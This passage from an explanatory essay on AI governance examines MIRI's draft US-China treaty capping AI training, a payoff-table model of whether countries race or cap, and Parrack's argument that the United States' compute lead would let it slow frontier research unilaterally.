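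Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Trump softened his position a little in early November, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

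Neither leader has proposed a cap. Xi's remark is more encouraging to people who want one, but it commits China to very little.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is the most complete version of what such an agreement might say. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would accept the limits on training runs and the chip monitoring described earlier, and would also give up some AI research, including work on more efficient training methods. An international technical body would run the inspections. People could keep using today's AI models.

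Members would not supply AI chips to countries outside the agreement unless inspectors could monitor them. If any country, inside or outside, seemed to be building dangerous AI, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. These start with measures such as sanctions and could, as a last resort, include military force.

A member could withdraw after giving notice, but it would have to help the others confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. If it refused, they could act against it, a risk Alberta did not face when it left the chicken plan.

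It may seem unfair to enforce a treaty against countries that never signed it. The Canadian egg agency did something similar to farmers in the Northwest Territories, though those farmers could at least appeal to a court. MIRI justifies such enforcement by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Governments that don't believe this will see the draft mainly as a threat from two superpowers.

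### Why an AI cap is harder to join

Two countries face different incentives from the two provinces. Suppose a future in which AI goes well is worth 100 to each country if neither is ahead. If one races while the other keeps to a cap, the racer gains 30 and the other loses 30. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 5% if both keep to the cap, 20% if one races, and 30% if both race.

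The racer then expects 0.8 × 130, or 104, when the other caps. The table gives the American result first:

| | China caps | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States caps** | 95, 95 | 56, 104 |
| **United States races** | 104, 56 | 70, 70 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 70 when they could have had 95. The two provinces had the same problem until they could close the border to eggs produced without quota. But closing the border to Chinese AI wouldn't restore the American result to 95, because a catastrophe in China would still reach the United States.

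The result changes if racing brings a smaller advantage. If the advantage is 15 instead of 30, a country that races against a capped rival gets 92, which is less than the 95 it would get by capping too. But a country that caps alone gets 68, slightly less than the 70 it would get by racing. Each country is therefore better off capping only if the other does, and in this example it should join if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to keep its word.

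Members of an agreement can reduce the advantage of racing by denying chips to countries that leave, so that a defector can't get as far ahead. Good inspections also reduce it, because the other members can respond before a cheat has gained much. In the example, a country that trusts the other to keep capping compute will stay in the agreement if the advantage of racing is below 18.75.

The numbers also depend on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. A government that puts the chances at 1%, 2% and 3% instead of 5%, 20% and 30% will race even for an advantage of 15. Egg farmers didn't need to agree about anything so uncertain, since they could see the low prices for themselves. A treaty would probably have to wait until both governments took the risk seriously.

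### Whether the United States could slow down alone

A company that pauses alone loses its place to a rival, as Anthropic has argued. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no company paused. The United States is better able to pause alone than a single company is, because it can restrain all its leading developers at once.

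In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that it could. American developers are only a few months ahead of Chinese developers in research, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. This is close to what the square-root rule in Gan's models would give.

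The American company could therefore give up much of its research compute before it fell behind. If both companies now use 66% of their compute for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company could cut that share to about 19% and still match the Chinese company's pace. At Larsen and Dean's cap of 15%, its research would be about 11% slower than the Chinese company's.

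Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft, since a lead is of little use if China can steal the models. The evidence about speed comes mostly from one company's bad year, but the argument about theft doesn't depend on that evidence.

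One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Suppose the leading American company has a quarter of American compute, or 2.25 times as much as all of China. If it kept to 15% of its compute for research while a pooled Chinese project used 66%, its research would go only about 72% as fast as China's. American companies could respond by pooling their own research, but they would again need protection from antitrust law.

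Export controls might also fail. If China doubled its compute while the American total stayed the same, the nine-to-one lead would fall to 4.5 to one. The leading American company's research would then be about 1.3 times as fast as its rival's, even without a cap.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident. Parrack suggests leaving a margin, for example by using twice as much compute for research as China does, which would make American research about 40% faster under the square-root rule. But American officials can't easily see how much compute Chinese companies use for research, and they might notice a breakthrough too late to catch up.

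If Parrack is right, the United States could begin to slow down without waiting for a treaty. But that would not stop China from building dangerous AI, and the United States would still need an agreement if Lifland is right that safety requires many years of slowdown.

The United States' compute lead could make that agreement harder to reach. A cap that froze today's shares would give China about a tenth of the two countries' combined compute, and Alberta left the chicken plan over a much smaller grievance. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a larger share or an end to the controls, and either concession would reduce the lead that lets the United States slow down alone.
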